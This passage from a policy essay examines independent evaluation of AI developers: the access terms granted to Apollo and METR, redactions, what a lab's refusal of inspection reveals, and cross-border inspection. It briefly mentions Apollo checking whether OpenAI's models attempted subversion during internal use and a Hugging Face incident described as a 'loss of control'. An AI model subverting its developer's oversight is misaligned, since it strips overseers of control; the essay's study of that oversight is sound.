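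| Publication | No company veto, but redactions in narrow categories | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
| Disputed redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This could discourage employees with the most worrying information from coming forward.

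Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

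Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much control. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but concluded that they fell short of Altman's promise. That seems fair. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and Apollo says the company may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but a team that can speak only to approved staff has less access than an employee.

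Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners have legal powers and the bank does not choose them, while METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

### When a developer or a state refuses

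Developers can decline to invite evaluators. As of late summer 2026, American companies did not even have to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face, according to Representative Suhas Subramanyam. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill to create a framework for independent oversight.

Courts can sometimes get information that evaluators can't, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, as Musk's case did. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and the lawyers choose what to ask for.

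Neither an American court nor METR can inspect a lab in China without permission, and Chinese inspectors would likewise need permission in California. Foreign inspections would require an agreement between the governments. A country that supplies advanced chips could make inspections a condition of sale, but a rival state might then buy elsewhere, smuggle chips or build its own. Without inspections, outsiders have to rely on intelligence and on testing whatever the lab releases.

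An evaluator that one government trusts may not reassure another. Chinese officials might read METR's reports on Anthropic and still suspect that an American organisation would conceal military work. METR cannot see customer data, so it might not know how a military customer was using Claude. An agreement between rivals would probably need inspectors from both countries, or from a body that both accept.

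Refusing inspection would also become more revealing if most developers accepted it. In the earlier example, secrecy raised the chance that a lab was hostile only from 20% to 27%, because most commercial labs were secretive too. Suppose that inspections became routine and only 10% of commercial labs refused them, while 90% of hostile labs still did:

P(hostile | refuses) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

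Voluntary programmes could therefore reveal something about developers that decline to join. This would work less well across borders, because a government might forbid all its labs to admit foreign inspectors. A refusal would then reflect the government's policy rather than the lab's aims.

### What access can reveal about intentions

Inspectors can find evidence of a developer's intentions in its contracts, written orders and budget. They can also compare what the developer promised with what it did, for example by checking whether managers delayed a release after staff found a fault. An embedded evaluator who stays for years could notice changes in the developer's aims that an inspector would miss on a single visit.

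The evaluations that began in 2026 mostly address different questions. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion and whether OpenAI's models have attempted it during internal use. The answers would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI can control its models, but would show little about what its executives plan to do with them.

Even close access may not reveal a developer's motives. OpenAI's founders worked with Altman for nearly two years and still questioned his, and executives can discuss their most sensitive plans by phone. Inspectors can more easily show that a developer lacks the means to carry out a hostile plan, for instance because it has too few chips or no hidden model. That finding would reassure a rival only if the rival believed it, and the American government did not believe the inspectors in Iraq.
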